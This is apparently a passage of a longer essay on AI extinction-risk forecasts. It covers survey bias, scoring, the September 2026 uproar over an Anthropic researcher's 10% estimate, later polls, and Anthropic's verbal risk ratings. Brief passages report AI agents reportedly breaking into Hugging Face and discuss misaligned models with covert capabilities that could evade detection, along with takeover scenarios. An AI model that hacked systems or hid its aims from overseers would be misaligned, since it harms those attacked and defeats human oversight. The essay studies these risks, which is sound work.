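The answer for 2100 changes fivefold depending on the scenario, so forecasters who underestimate how fast AI will develop will probably also underestimate the risk by their own standards. This panel may have done so. When *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) introduced the panel, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. AI did so in less than a year. Murphy and colleagues also found that only about half of the variation in the forecasts came from disagreement between experts. The other half came from each expert's own uncertainty, which a single published median does not show.

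In September 2026 the institute put the same kind of question to AI models. Its Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a project in which Tetlock takes part, publishes the median forecast of four leading models, which do their own web research every week and give a short rationale with each probability (Forecasting Research Institute, *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)*, 2026). On 10 September the median forecast for the chance of AI killing at least a tenth of humanity was 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. The last two figures are well above the human experts' 2% and 5%. The individual models' forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5% (Forecasting Research Institute, *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts*, 2026).

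There is some reason to take the AI models' forecasts seriously, because in July 2026 an AI model matched superforecasters on the institute's own test. But the test used ordinary forecasting questions, and Alexander notes that AI forecasters, too, have done badly at predicting AI progress. The models can also read the human panels' published numbers when they search the web, so the two sets of forecasts may not be independent. All four models came from OpenAI and Anthropic, so people who doubt those companies' right to judge the danger they create may not be reassured by their models' odds.

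### How the same opinions give different headlines

Suppose that AI Impacts emailed 100 researchers to ask about extinction or permanent disempowerment, and that the more worried ones were more likely to reply:

| Researcher's estimate | Emailed | Replied |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 60 | 6 |
| 5% | 30 | 6 |
| 50% | 10 | 5 |

Among all 100 researchers, the median estimate is 1% and the mean is 7.1%. Among the 17 who replied, the median is 5% and the mean is 16.8%, close to the real results of 2023. If every researcher thinks a third of these bad outcomes would be extinction and the rest disempowerment, the median for extinction alone is 1.7% among those who replied and 0.33% among all 100. A newspaper could therefore accurately report figures from 0.3% to 17%, a fiftyfold range, based on the same researchers' unchanged views.

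These reply rates are invented, and nobody knows how the real non-respondents would have answered. AI Impacts tried to limit the bias by saying little about the subject in its invitations, but critics still consider non-response one of the surveys' serious weaknesses.

Neither the median nor the mean is always the right summary. The median describes the respondent in the middle and ignores how extreme the others are. Someone who thinks each respondent is equally likely to be right should use the mean to calculate an expected loss, but a few high estimates can account for most of the result. In the example, the five people who said 50% account for 87% of it.

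The definition of the disaster can matter even more. For the period to 2050, the institute's 2026 panel gave a 2% chance of AI killing a tenth of humanity, but a 62% chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. Metaculus forecasters gave an AI catastrophe, if one happened, only a 30% chance of reducing the population by 95% or more.

Definitions of catastrophe that set thresholds for both deaths and money imply an exchange rate between them, much as a regulator does when it prices a life. Saeri and colleagues equate a million deaths with $100 billion, or $100,000 a death. AIRO's designers equate 100,000 deaths with $220 billion, or $2.2 million a death, and the 2026 panel's threshold works out at $2 billion a death. Saeri and colleagues warn that their thresholds may not be equivalent, and none of these groups set out to value a life. But the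 rates determine which kind of disaster the forecasters are mostly predicting. At $100,000 a death, a costly disaster with few victims easily qualifies as a catastrophe, while at $2 billion a fatal accident will usually reach the threshold for deaths before the one for money.

### One P(doom) for several futures

Some AI safety researchers also complain that P(doom) conflates different events. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the standard method of training AI on human feedback, separated them in a 2023 post, *My views on "doom"*. He gave three estimates that could each be called his P(doom): a 20% chance that most humans would die within ten years of the arrival of powerful AI, a 22% chance that AI would take over, and a 46% chance that humanity would somehow irreversibly spoil its future within those ten years.

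A precise definition can still leave out outcomes that people fear. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI. The study defined an existential catastrophe as extinction or a collapse that kept the world's economy or population tiny for a million years. The worried group gave a 20% chance of this by 2100, and the sceptics gave 0.12%. But some researchers expect an AI takeover to bring rapid economic growth and leave many people alive without any power. Someone who was sure of such a takeover could answer zero under this definition.

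When Rosenberg and colleagues asked about the next thousand years, and included large falls in population or well-being, the two groups' answers were 40% and 30%. Much of the disagreement behind their earlier estimates, which were more than a hundred times apart, was about how soon a disaster would come and what would count as one.

Another objection to P(doom) is that it predicts the future like the weather, when people can still change it. A reader commenting under Narayanan and Kapoor's essay compared P(doom) with the odds of an asteroid impact. Astronomers can leave human action out of their estimate and then ask whether to deflect the asteroid, but AI forecasters can't leave it out because there would be no AI without it. They have to guess what companies and governments will do, and they usually don't say what they guessed.

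Two people can both have a P(doom) of 10% but disagree about whether strict safety rules would help. One might put the chance of disaster at 2% with the rules and 42% without them, and think it 80% likely that governments will adopt them (0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 42% = 10%). The other might put the chance at 10% either way. The first has a strong reason to campaign for the rules and the second has none, but both would give the same answer in a survey.

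Asking for separate odds under each policy would show the difference, and the precaution scenario in the 272-expert survey was a step towards this. But such questions have the same problem that the Pentagon's market had with troop withdrawals. Governments may adopt strict rules only after AI has begun to look dangerous, so forecasters might expect more disasters with strict rules than without them, even if the rules help. AI forecasters were also markedly worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones when the institute tested them in about 2025. Alexander reports that the institute is now studying cause and effect with a computer strategy game, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and watch what happens.

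### Why nobody can score a forecast of extinction

Tetlock's usual method, as Harford describes it, is to tie a forecast to something measurable, set a deadline and wait. Many contests then use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the result (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower scores are better. If humanity survives, a forecaster who gave extinction a 10% chance scores 0.01 (0.1²) and one who gave it 0.1% scores 0.000001. If humanity dies out, the first forecaster would score better, but nobody would be left to work out the scores. The only result anyone can record therefore favours the lower forecast, whatever the true odds were. Contracts that pay out on extinction fail for the same reason, since the winners could not collect.

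Narayanan and Kapoor worry about the opposite incentive. Some contests use a logarithmic score, which gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigned zero probability to an event that then happens. They argue that an unsure forecaster should therefore report the high end of their range. This worry is reasonable for rare disasters that leave survivors. After extinction, nobody would be left to apply the penalty, so it could affect extinction forecasts only if forecasters had learned the habit of reporting high on other questions.

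Researchers can instead ask about disasters smaller than extinction. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI gained certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. Even these forecasts are slow to test, because the chance of 20 years without such an epidemic is 74% at the higher rate and 94% at the lower one. AIRO also covers much smaller losses, which happen often enough to test estimates sooner, but its users must then judge how much they can infer about extinction from a billion-dollar accident.

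Short-term indicators are another option. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters and drew up 75 questions whose answers would change people's estimates of extinction risk. Similarly, AIRO's models link their forecast of a catastrophe by 2030 to a general index of AI ability. The forecast rises by a factor of 1.42 if the best score in March 2027 is in the upper part of the predicted range. Such indicators let people see whether a forecaster updates consistently, but they may not resolve much disagreement. The worried and sceptical groups in Rosenberg and colleagues' study searched together for events before 2030 that would bring their views closer, and one of the best they found would be expected to close only about 5% of the gap.

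A third approach, reciprocal scoring, rewards people for predicting what other forecasters will say. Forecasters who can't communicate with the others, and who expect them to think carefully, do best by thinking carefully themselves and reporting what they conclude. Forecasts of the effects of Covid-19 policies made this way were as good as forecasts scored in the usual way. The 2022 tournament used reciprocal scoring for its long-range questions. But the method measures agreement, so a group that shares a mistake will earn high scores. Narayanan and Kapoor add that the tournament's medians are now public, so a participant in the next one could do well by copying them with small adjustments. The answers might then move closer together even if nobody had learned more about AI.

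### Do governments owe citizens better reasons?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue against using these numbers because they think a liberal democracy needs better grounds for restricting its citizens than a disputed belief that a sensible person could refuse to share. If two people announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, people would ask for their evidence. A government that restricts AI because of a forecast should likewise explain the evidence to its citizens, particularly when the burden falls mostly on some of them. Their example is a ban on releasing powerful models for anyone to download, which would hurt the people and companies that rely on such models.

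Narayanan and Kapoor then argue that forecasters cannot explain their estimates, because they have neither past cases to count nor a tested theory. The tournament's participants wrote out their reasoning at length, but Narayanan and Kapoor think it reads like ordinary people's speculation. One example is the idea that an AI might accidentally wipe out humanity by cooling the planet to make computers run faster. Selection may also push the estimates up, since people who believe that AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people worried about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Averaging many answers would not remove this bias if most respondents share it.

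They think high stakes make weak evidence more dangerous, because even a 1% chance multiplied by billions of lives seems to justify almost any policy, including a halt to AI development. They would rather "cut the charade of quantification" and have people state their fears in words. They also say governments should ignore surveys that just collect researchers' guesses and publish the average.

This is a strong argument against treating a median as a finding about the world, but it is less convincing as a rule about who must justify their position. Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden of proof on those who want to restrict AI, because restrictions limit freedom. Yet people who build a dangerous technology also impose risks on everyone else, and citizens could ask a government that permits it for reasons they can check. If nobody can justify a high estimate of the risk, the same is true of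 a very low one.

Defenders of the numbers reply that words conceal disagreement. Both groups in Rosenberg and colleagues' study could have signed a statement that AI might pose a serious risk, even though one group's estimate of the probability was over a hundred times higher than the other's. *Experts Identified The Gravest Health Threats Facing Humanity* (Dockrill, 2026) reports that in October 2026 a commission of the medical journal *The Lancet* judged malicious AI to have "extinction potential" despite its low probability. A reader can't tell whether "low" means 5% or 0.01%. Numbers also make it easier to see how expectations change. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, who helped to run the tournament, compares it to the surveys of economists' inflation forecasts that have run since the 1960s. He wants a similar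 record of what people expected from AI and from policies to control it.

They also argue that a government implies a number even when it refuses to use one. Suppose a rule would cost $10 billion and halve the chance of an AI accident that does $2 trillion of damage. The rule's expected benefit exceeds its cost if the chance of the accident is above 1%, so an official who rejects it as too expensive has acted as if the chance were lower. As with the implied prices of life in old safety rules, this gives only a limit, and the official may have had other reasons. But somebody has to compare likelihoods at some point, and a threat left off a list for lack of a number gets the same attention as one with a probability of zero. The *Lancet* commission left asteroids and supervolcanoes out of its top category because they were too improbable, and left out "mirror life", a kind of synthetic organism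 that nobody has yet made, because it was too early to quantify the danger.

Narayanan and Kapoor propose choosing policies that work across the whole range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. That is sensible where such policies exist. One of their readers asked whether the policies should also be good enough if the risk turns out to be high. A measure cheap enough to be worthwhile if there is no risk may well be too weak if the risk is 10%. For expensive measures, officials can't avoid judging the odds, although they could explain their judgment with evidence about what AI systems can do and need not base it on a survey median.

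### Objections that would stop the questions, and objections that would change them

Organisers can address most of these complaints by asking better questions. They can make P(doom) less ambiguous by specifying the event, the number of deaths and the date, and they can ask for separate odds under different policies. They can accompany questions about extinction with others whose answers will eventually be known. They can also report how many people refused to answer, and show the full distribution of estimates alongside the median.

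Narayanan and Kapoor object only to governments acting on extinction odds, though they also want forecasters to explain their methods. Published medians could influence the next round of forecasts, which is a reason to collect the new answers before releasing the old ones but not a reason to stop asking for forecasts.

The objection to asking for forecasts at all is that nobody knows anything relevant, so even a carefully worded question measures only the respondent's mood. The AI Impacts result, in which a narrower event got a higher estimate than a broader one, and the tournament's failure to change minds both lend this some support. But the experts' forecasts also rise when they assume faster AI progress and fall when they assume precautions, as they should if the experts are reasoning about causes. This makes comparisons between scenarios more useful than the absolute probabilities. An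 expert can have good reasons to think rapid progress is five times as dangerous as slow progress without having a good reason to put the odds at 10% and 2% rather than 1% and 0.2%.

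## The September 2026 uproar over one researcher's extinction estimate

AI researchers had been giving survey organisers their estimates of the odds of human extinction for ten years before most people heard about it. In September 2026 a researcher at Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, posted his own estimate on the social network X. Some people were angry that he had given a number, but polls and the political reaction suggest that many more were worried about the danger itself.

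### The posts

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced that he was leaving Anthropic and the AI industry. He had worked for about three years at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote, and he accused both of "gambling with our lives" by racing to build an AI that could improve itself. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, but did not call it fake. Coxon said researchers could see the dangers but carried on because they believed a competitor would move faster if they stopped.

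Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), replied that evening, American time: "Jacob is correct here; we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He personally put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, and was "not clearly on track to" have such a plan.

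Within days, Coxon's post had over 110 million views according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, and over 150 million according to a Bloomberg count cited in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026). The number of people who saw it was probably smaller, since one person can view a post several times.

Other researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI supported the warning. Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board that week, wrote that he expected people to permanently lose control of superintelligence if they built it without more robust alignment, and that most people could then die. Samuel Marks of Anthropic said that AI developers believe their technology could cause extinction, and that more senior ones are generally more concerned. Senior staff may worry more because they know more, or the worried people may simply have been there longest.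 Benthall notes that fear of extinction was part of what motivated many founders of AI companies.

### Why this estimate spread

Hubinger's figure was not unusually high, so its size explains little of the uproar. Axios lists several estimates that had been public for some time. Geoffrey Hinton had estimated a 10–20% chance that AI causes human extinction, and Elon Musk had put the risk as high as 20%. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had told Axios in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", which could include outcomes short of extinction.

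Hubinger's job probably explains more of the uproar. Axios asks readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety telling them before take-off that the next generation of aircraft has a one in ten chance of ending in catastrophe, and that Boeing still doesn't know how to make it safe. Hubinger was responsible for the problem at Anthropic, and he said the company had not solved it. That statement didn't depend on his 10% estimate, and he was in a good position to know whether it was true.

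Coxon's resignation made the warning more believable too. According to Constantin, Coxon left after roughly four months at Anthropic and two months before he would have received his shares. The passages journalists quoted from his post contain an accusation but no percentage, so many readers may have learned of the accusation before they saw Hubinger's number.

The timing also helped the warning spread. In the year before the posts, AI had become much better at working without supervision, hacking and speeding up AI research. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Americans were already unhappy with AI because of jobs, electricity bills and data centres. These conditions may explain why a warning spread so widely in 2026, but they don't explain why this particular warning did.

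People changed the estimate as they repeated it. The Information's *Why An Anthropic Researcher's Terminator-Style Warning Caught Fire* described it as a warning about what Hubinger's company believed, although the 10% was his personal figure. Shendruk gave the deadline as 2030, perhaps because Coxon had written about the end of the decade. The earlier deadline makes the estimate much more alarming, because if the risk were the same every year, a 10% chance over ten years would be only about 4% by the end of 2030.

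### "A hunch with a percent sign"

Shendruk, a data journalist, called P(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign". She argued that when a well-known expert states one, only the expert's reputation supports it. Gold similarly complained that most people who hear "10%" from the head of alignment science at Anthropic will assume it is an expert estimate. He contrasted this with the Covid-19 pandemic, which epidemiologists could compare with earlier outbreaks and analyze using biological mechanisms that other scientists had tested.

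Gold also pointed out that Hubinger left college in 2019 and that both Hubinger and Coxon had less than ten years' professional experience. This is the weaker part of his case, because if nobody has evidence about AI extinction, as Gold says, a longer career would not provide any. Hinton also gave similar odds after decades in the field.

He wrote that researchers could still explain how things might go wrong, because "warning people does not require a made-up probability". Leaving out the number would stop readers from mistaking a guess for a measurement, but they would have to guess what the speaker meant, as with the *Lancet* commission's "low" probability. Axios partly defends the number, saying that inside an AI company a 10% P(doom) can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. Hubinger did write "I personally think", but most of his readers had never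 worked in such a company and could not be expected to know the convention.

The mathematician Gowers took a different approach in October, setting out to examine the arguments one layer at a time. He would start with whatever occurs to a newcomer, then take the usual replies, then the replies to those, and so on. He had avoided the subject partly because he feared where it would lead. He wondered whether he could look his young grandson in the face if he came to believe there was a 30% chance that AI would kill everyone within five years and made no big effort to reduce it. He took up the subject after agreeing to advise a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety.

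Gowers's main argument in January 2025 was that an AI would need wants before it could want to kill anyone. A common reply is that a chess program can play to win without feelings. A sceptic can answer that the program pursues only the goal its makers gave it. Someone worried about AI can respond that nobody knows how to specify a modern AI's goals that exactly. By October Gowers thought his earlier arguments had mostly belonged to the first layer, but he was "far too uncertain" to press any view on his readers.

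This method answers part of Gold's complaint, because readers can check an argument without trusting the person who makes it. But it doesn't produce a probability, since two people could agree about every reply and still disagree about the risk, with one putting it at 1% and the other at 30%.

### Fear, marketing and distraction

Bryan Cantrill complained about irresponsible fear in *The Contagion of Fear*. Hubinger's defenders can reply that Hubinger was giving his honest opinion of his own work. Had he kept quiet, people would have gone on believing that the problem was under control, which he thought was false. CERN's instruction to say "zero" shows the drawback of withholding a number from the public, although CERN's staff believed their machine was safe.

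Other people suspected marketing. Anthropic was weeks away from a public share sale that could value it at $2 trillion, and Axios reports that many people saw Hubinger's post as either a communications blunder or calculated "fear marketing". The marketing theory has some logic, since warning that a product could end the world implies that the product is powerful. But an employee who announces that his company has no plan to control its future products also gives investors a reason to stay away, and The Information reported that the warning might complicate the sale. Coxon told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain by "juicing up" Anthropic's valuation. That is a good answer for Coxon, but it doesn't apply to Hubinger, who still worked there.

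Shendruk called P(doom) a distraction from harms AI is already causing. The AI Incident Database, a public record of such harms, had collected more than 1,600 cases. In one, a self-driving Waymo car struck a child in California. In another, scammers used faked videos of the Canadian prime minister to cheat an 86-year-old woman out of nearly $1 million.

Benthall thought that the warnings also distracted people from other ways to prevent a catastrophe. He used a standard formula:

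Risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability

If the fear is that somebody will use AI to design a deadly virus, the hazard is the chance that someone releases it, the exposure is everyone it might reach, and the vulnerability is how likely they are to die from it. Better public health could halve the vulnerability, and so the risk, whether or not an AI designed the virus. Benthall found it odd that the warnings made people anxious about AI and not about underinvestment in epidemiology or nuclear disarmament. The argument is a good one for viruses and bombs but less helpful against an AI that takes control by itself, although Benthall thinks social scientists could study how people might resist one.

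It is hard to tell whether talk of extinction crowds out other worries. Three weeks after the posts, 52% of Americans polled by Quinnipiac University were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% were more concerned about AI agents acting on their own. So the uproar had not made rogue AI the main worry for most people, though it may have taken some attention from everyday harms like those in the database.

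### The right to take the risk

Coxon's own objection was that private companies should not be deciding alone whether to develop AI of this kind. The computer scientist Cal Newport put it more bluntly in the title of a blog post, writing that Anthropic had "just threatened to kill billions of people". Hubinger had meant to warn people, not threaten them. But Newport's wording is easier to understand if Hubinger is right, because a company that believes its work has a 10% chance of killing everyone and continues anyway is imposing that risk on people who never agreed to it.

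The usual reply is that if one company stopped, the lead would go to whoever worried least. Stanciuc calls this a trap, because everyone in it seems to believe that the danger is real and that nobody can stop alone. The reply may explain why a careful researcher stays at such a company, but it doesn't give the company the right to take the risk on everyone's behalf. If anything, it is a reason for somebody with authority over all the companies to set a limit.

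On 12 September the New York Times reported that Amodei had published an essay urging the leading American AI companies to cooperate on slowing down. Musk and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, endorsed it, according to Landymore (2026) in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*. A joint slowdown would ease the fear of falling behind a rival, but it would only partly satisfy Coxon, since the companies would still be making the decision.

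People angry at the estimate wanted something different from people angry at the risk. Gold would have been largely satisfied if Hubinger had deleted the percentage and kept the warning. That change would not have addressed Coxon's complaint, which was about what the companies were doing. He saw the estimate as useful evidence because it came from someone still working at one of them. None of these critics argued that human life is too sacred for anyone to state such odds, which fits the idea that stating odds offends people less than setting a price.

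### The response in Washington

A senior Pentagon official dismissed the warning as a "doom loop", according to Constantin. Senator Bernie Sanders, who had proposed a ban on superintelligence, responded to it by announcing a briefing for senators the following week on what he called AI's "extraordinary dangers".

President Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax" on 14 September, the Associated Press reported. But in a poll taken between 13 and 15 September, 60% of people who had voted for him in 2024 saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity. By early November he was telling reporters that he didn't mind "guardrails" provided they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters. This was a change of tone about rules for AI, but it did not commit him to any estimate of the danger.

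### Did the number change public opinion?

That poll was the first large one after the posts. The research firm Public First ran it online for Politico. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% of respondents called the risk of advanced AI destroying humanity "almost certain", 20% "significant" and 26% "moderate". These add up to 63%, which many reports rounded up to two-thirds. Another 22% saw a very small risk or none. Landymore's headline goes further than the poll, because people who called the risk moderate were not necessarily terrified, and the word "now" implies a change that a single poll cannot show.

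To measure a change, we need earlier polls. YouGov asked about AI and extinction in 2023. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* covers a survey from late 2024, and Yahoo/YouGov (2025) and the magazine The Argument ran later ones. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) came out three weeks after the posts.

| Poll | When and who | Answer counted | Share |
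|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | April 2023, adults | AI at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity | 44% |
| MarketingProfs | 27 Nov–3 Dec 2024, 1,110 adults | Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race | 36% |
| Yahoo/YouGov | 23–27 Oct 2025, 1,770 adults | AI likely to destroy humanity one day | A majority |
| The Argument | 29 May–3 June 2026, 3,008 voters | Extinction by AI likely | About a quarter |
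| Politico and Public First | 13–15 Sept 2026, 2,064 adults | At least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity | 63% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Released 30 Sept 2026, adults | Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% |

The questions differed between polls, so the rise from a quarter to nearly three-quarters over four months in the last three rows doesn't show that worry surged. The result had also fallen from a majority to a quarter between October 2025 and June 2026, and nothing suggests that Americans had suddenly stopped worrying. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% can consistently say that it isn't likely, that the risk is moderate and that they are very concerned. That person would count as unworried in The Argument's poll and as worried in Politico's and Quinnipiac's.

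Answers to such questions may also be fairly imprecise. Android Central reports that 61% of respondents in the October 2025 poll thought it likely that AI would keep improving but never surpass human intelligence. A majority also thought it likely that AI would destroy humanity, so at least one in ten must have thought both likely. The two views are compatible, because people could use a less intelligent AI to destroy humanity, but the overlap suggests that many people who answered "likely" were not imagining the superintelligence that Hubinger fears.

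A better test is to ask the same question before and after. Quinnipiac did this with a broader question, whether AI will do more harm than good in people's daily lives:

- April 2025: 44% said more harm
- March 2026: 55%
- September 2026: 53%

The rise came before the posts, and the uproar did not add to it. This is only weak evidence that the estimate had no effect, because a person could become more afraid of extinction without changing their mind about daily life.

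YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) provides some evidence on the other side. In its poll of 18 to 21 September, 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. Even if concern did jump that month, Hubinger's estimate was only one possible cause. Coxon's accusation, Amodei's essay and further news about the Hugging Face attack all reached the public in the same few weeks. Quinnipiac introduced its results by mentioning recent warnings about rogue AI agents, not anybody's odds of extinction.

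The polls therefore show that most Americans were worried after the uproar, but not that the number caused their worry. A pollster could test this fairly cheaply by showing Hubinger's estimate to a random half of a sample and the same warning without the percentage to the other half. Any difference between the two groups' answers would be due to the number.

The September polls help explain the anger. About half of Politico's respondents thought that AI leaders who warned of extinction believed their own warnings, while 26% thought they were marketing their products. Yet in Quinnipiac's poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Many people therefore probably thought these leaders were sincere but still did not trust them. An honest estimate would not solve that problem, because people can believe a company's warning about a danger and still not want the company to be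 in charge of managing it.

Most people also wanted AI companies to change what they were doing. In Politico's poll, 48% agreed that AI was already good enough and that developers should pause to reduce the risks, while 31% wanted them to continue because of the benefits. Quinnipiac offered more choices, and 47% wanted to slow down while 30% wanted to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise reported that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed them down. These answers are mostly about AI development itself, whereas the protesters in 2003 had made the environmental agency drop a calculation.

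### A warning without a figure

In November Christiano warned again, telling an audience in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to Forbes Australia. He gave no number, so listeners could not tell whether he had raised his 2023 estimate of 22%. He had probably become more worried, given the three-year timeframe, but by "high" he could have meant 20% or 60%.

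Christiano may have said "high" just because he thought a word suited a public lecture better than a percentage, so his choice does not show that AI companies had told their staff to stop giving numbers. Calling the risk "high" was the kind of warning Gold had asked for, since nobody could mistake the word for a measurement. But a listener could still ask what evidence Christiano had that the risk was high, just as Gold had asked where Hubinger got his 10%.

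## What AI companies publish in place of a probability

When Christiano called the risk of an AI takeover "high", he used the kind of wording that AI companies use in their official documents. Anthropic's documents from 2026 show the main forms:

| Document | Purpose | Anthropic's wording |
|---|---|---|
| Share prospectus | Warns investors how they could lose money | Advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" |
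| Risk report | Rates the danger from the company's existing models | The risk is "low" |
| Safety framework | Sets the point at which the company should have stronger protections | "A doubling of the pace of progress" because of AI |
| Safety case | Argues from evidence that a system is safe enough | "Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities" |

None of these wordings includes a probability of catastrophe, although some of the company's staff state their own in public.

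### The prospectus

Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October 2026, about three weeks before its shares began trading. It warned that advanced AI could threaten humanity's existence, particularly if people misused it, turned it into a weapon or let it act with little supervision. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counted 93 pages of risk factors out of 335, or 28%. In an earlier draft, risks took up about 80 pages and the description of the business 48, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026). SpaceX, which owns the rival developer xAI, devoted about 38 of 277 pages (14%) to risks.

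The length of a company's risk section is a poor measure of how dangerous its technology is. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) compared the word counts of technology companies' risk sections. Anthropic's had 69,800 words and Meta's had 15,600, but Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers, used 50,400, and hardly anyone expects quantum computers to cause human extinction. Much of Anthropic's section covers ordinary problems, such as losing key staff or running short of computing power.

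*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic acknowledged concern about existential risk "within our organization" and warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI accident. Press accounts of the filing quote no probability for either danger. Nolan reports that Amodei, the chief executive, has put his own P(doom) at between 10% and 25%, but Amodei gave that estimate outside the filing.

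Before Anthropic filed its S-1, the website The State of AI predicted that lawyers would turn talk of extinction into talk of regulation, liability and damage to reputation. The prediction was about half right, since Anthropic named existential risk outright but usually described runaway AI as something that could hurt its business. Mowshowitz (2026), a writer who follows AI safety, complains in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing, that the company mentioned existential risk only briefly and played down the danger.

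### What securities law requires

The Securities and Exchange Commission requires companies to discuss the material factors that make their shares a risky investment, but American securities law does not require them to give the odds of a disaster. A fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. The Supreme Court held in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) that the materiality of an event that might never happen depends on both its probability and its size. A small chance of a disaster that would destroy the company can therefore be material. The company's lawyers have to consider the probability, at least roughly, but they can publish the result as a warning in words.

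Publishing a number would also bring legal risks. Congress protects many forecasts by listed companies from investors' lawsuits, but it excluded forecasts made in a company's first public share sale. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that even a sincere opinion in a share-sale filing can mislead investors if the company leaves out important facts about the basis for it. If Anthropic had put the chance of catastrophe at 2% in its filing, investors could later have asked who produced the figure, how many colleagues disagreed and whether the filing should have disclosed the disagreement. A broad warning raises fewer of these questions.

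### What "low" could mean

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers the models the company had on 15 July. It rates the risk from misalignment, meaning that a model acts in ways its makers would find clearly objectionable, as "low". The company's first such report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), rated the risk "very low, but not fully negligible", and in February 2026 Anthropic rated it "very low but not negligible".

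The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic attributed the August change to recent incidents in cybersecurity tests, but added that its arguments probably still supported "very low". Readers therefore can't tell how much the danger had grown, or whether Anthropic thought it had grown.

The report's method resembles a calculation. According to Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic defines the risk as the expected catastrophic harm from misaligned models. It then splits each kind of misalignment into the probability that it exists, the harm it would do, and the share of that harm that nobody would prevent. But the company fills in words where the numbers would go. It calls hidden misalignment that is severe and affects most of what a model does "very unlikely", and says that people are "somewhat likely" to prevent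 a catastrophe from it. Two readers could turn those words into quite different numbers (the middle row is a guess by each, because Anthropic gives no rating for it):

| | Worried reader | Relaxed reader |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the misalignment exists | 5% | 1% |
| Chance that it would cause a catastrophe if nobody intervened | 10% | 1% |
| Chance that nobody prevents the catastrophe | 40% | 30% |
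| Chance of catastrophe from this source | 0.2% | 0.003% |

The worried reader's answer is 1 in 500 and the relaxed reader's is about 1 in 33,000. Either reader could call their own answer "low". If the catastrophe would kill a million people, the expected death toll is 2,000 in the first case and about 30 in the second.

Other institutions that use such words publish the numerical ranges they stand for. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses "very unlikely" for a chance of 10% or less, while American intelligence agencies use it for 5% to 20%. Mowshowitz found no strict definition of how Anthropic separates "very low", "low" and "medium". He read the same evidence and was inclined to call the risk "medium", but without one, nobody can say whether he and the company disagree about the danger or only about what to call it.

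Evan Hubinger was one of two internal reviewers of the 2025 report, less than a year before he posted his extinction estimate. The two statements can both be honest, because the report covered models that already existed, while his estimate covered models that nobody had built yet. He could consistently believe that nearly all the danger lies in later years. The report's "low" applies only to the models it covered and should not be read as Anthropic's view of AI in general.

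### A safety case that depends on one claim

The misalignment part of Anthropic's report is close to a safety case, a document that older industries have used for decades. British offshore oil operators have had to write them since the early 1990s, after the Piper Alpha platform exploded and killed 167 people. Safety cases can include probabilities, and those for nuclear plants usually do. Anthropic instead builds its argument from eight main claims stated in words.

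The most important claim in Anthropic's report is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, which would let them plan or act without leaving signs that people could detect. If that is true, the company's failure to find severe misalignment is good evidence that there is none. Otherwise, a misaligned model might look just like a safe one, and Anthropic acknowledges that many of the other claims would fail too. Someone who judged each claim separately and multiplied the results would therefore be too confident.

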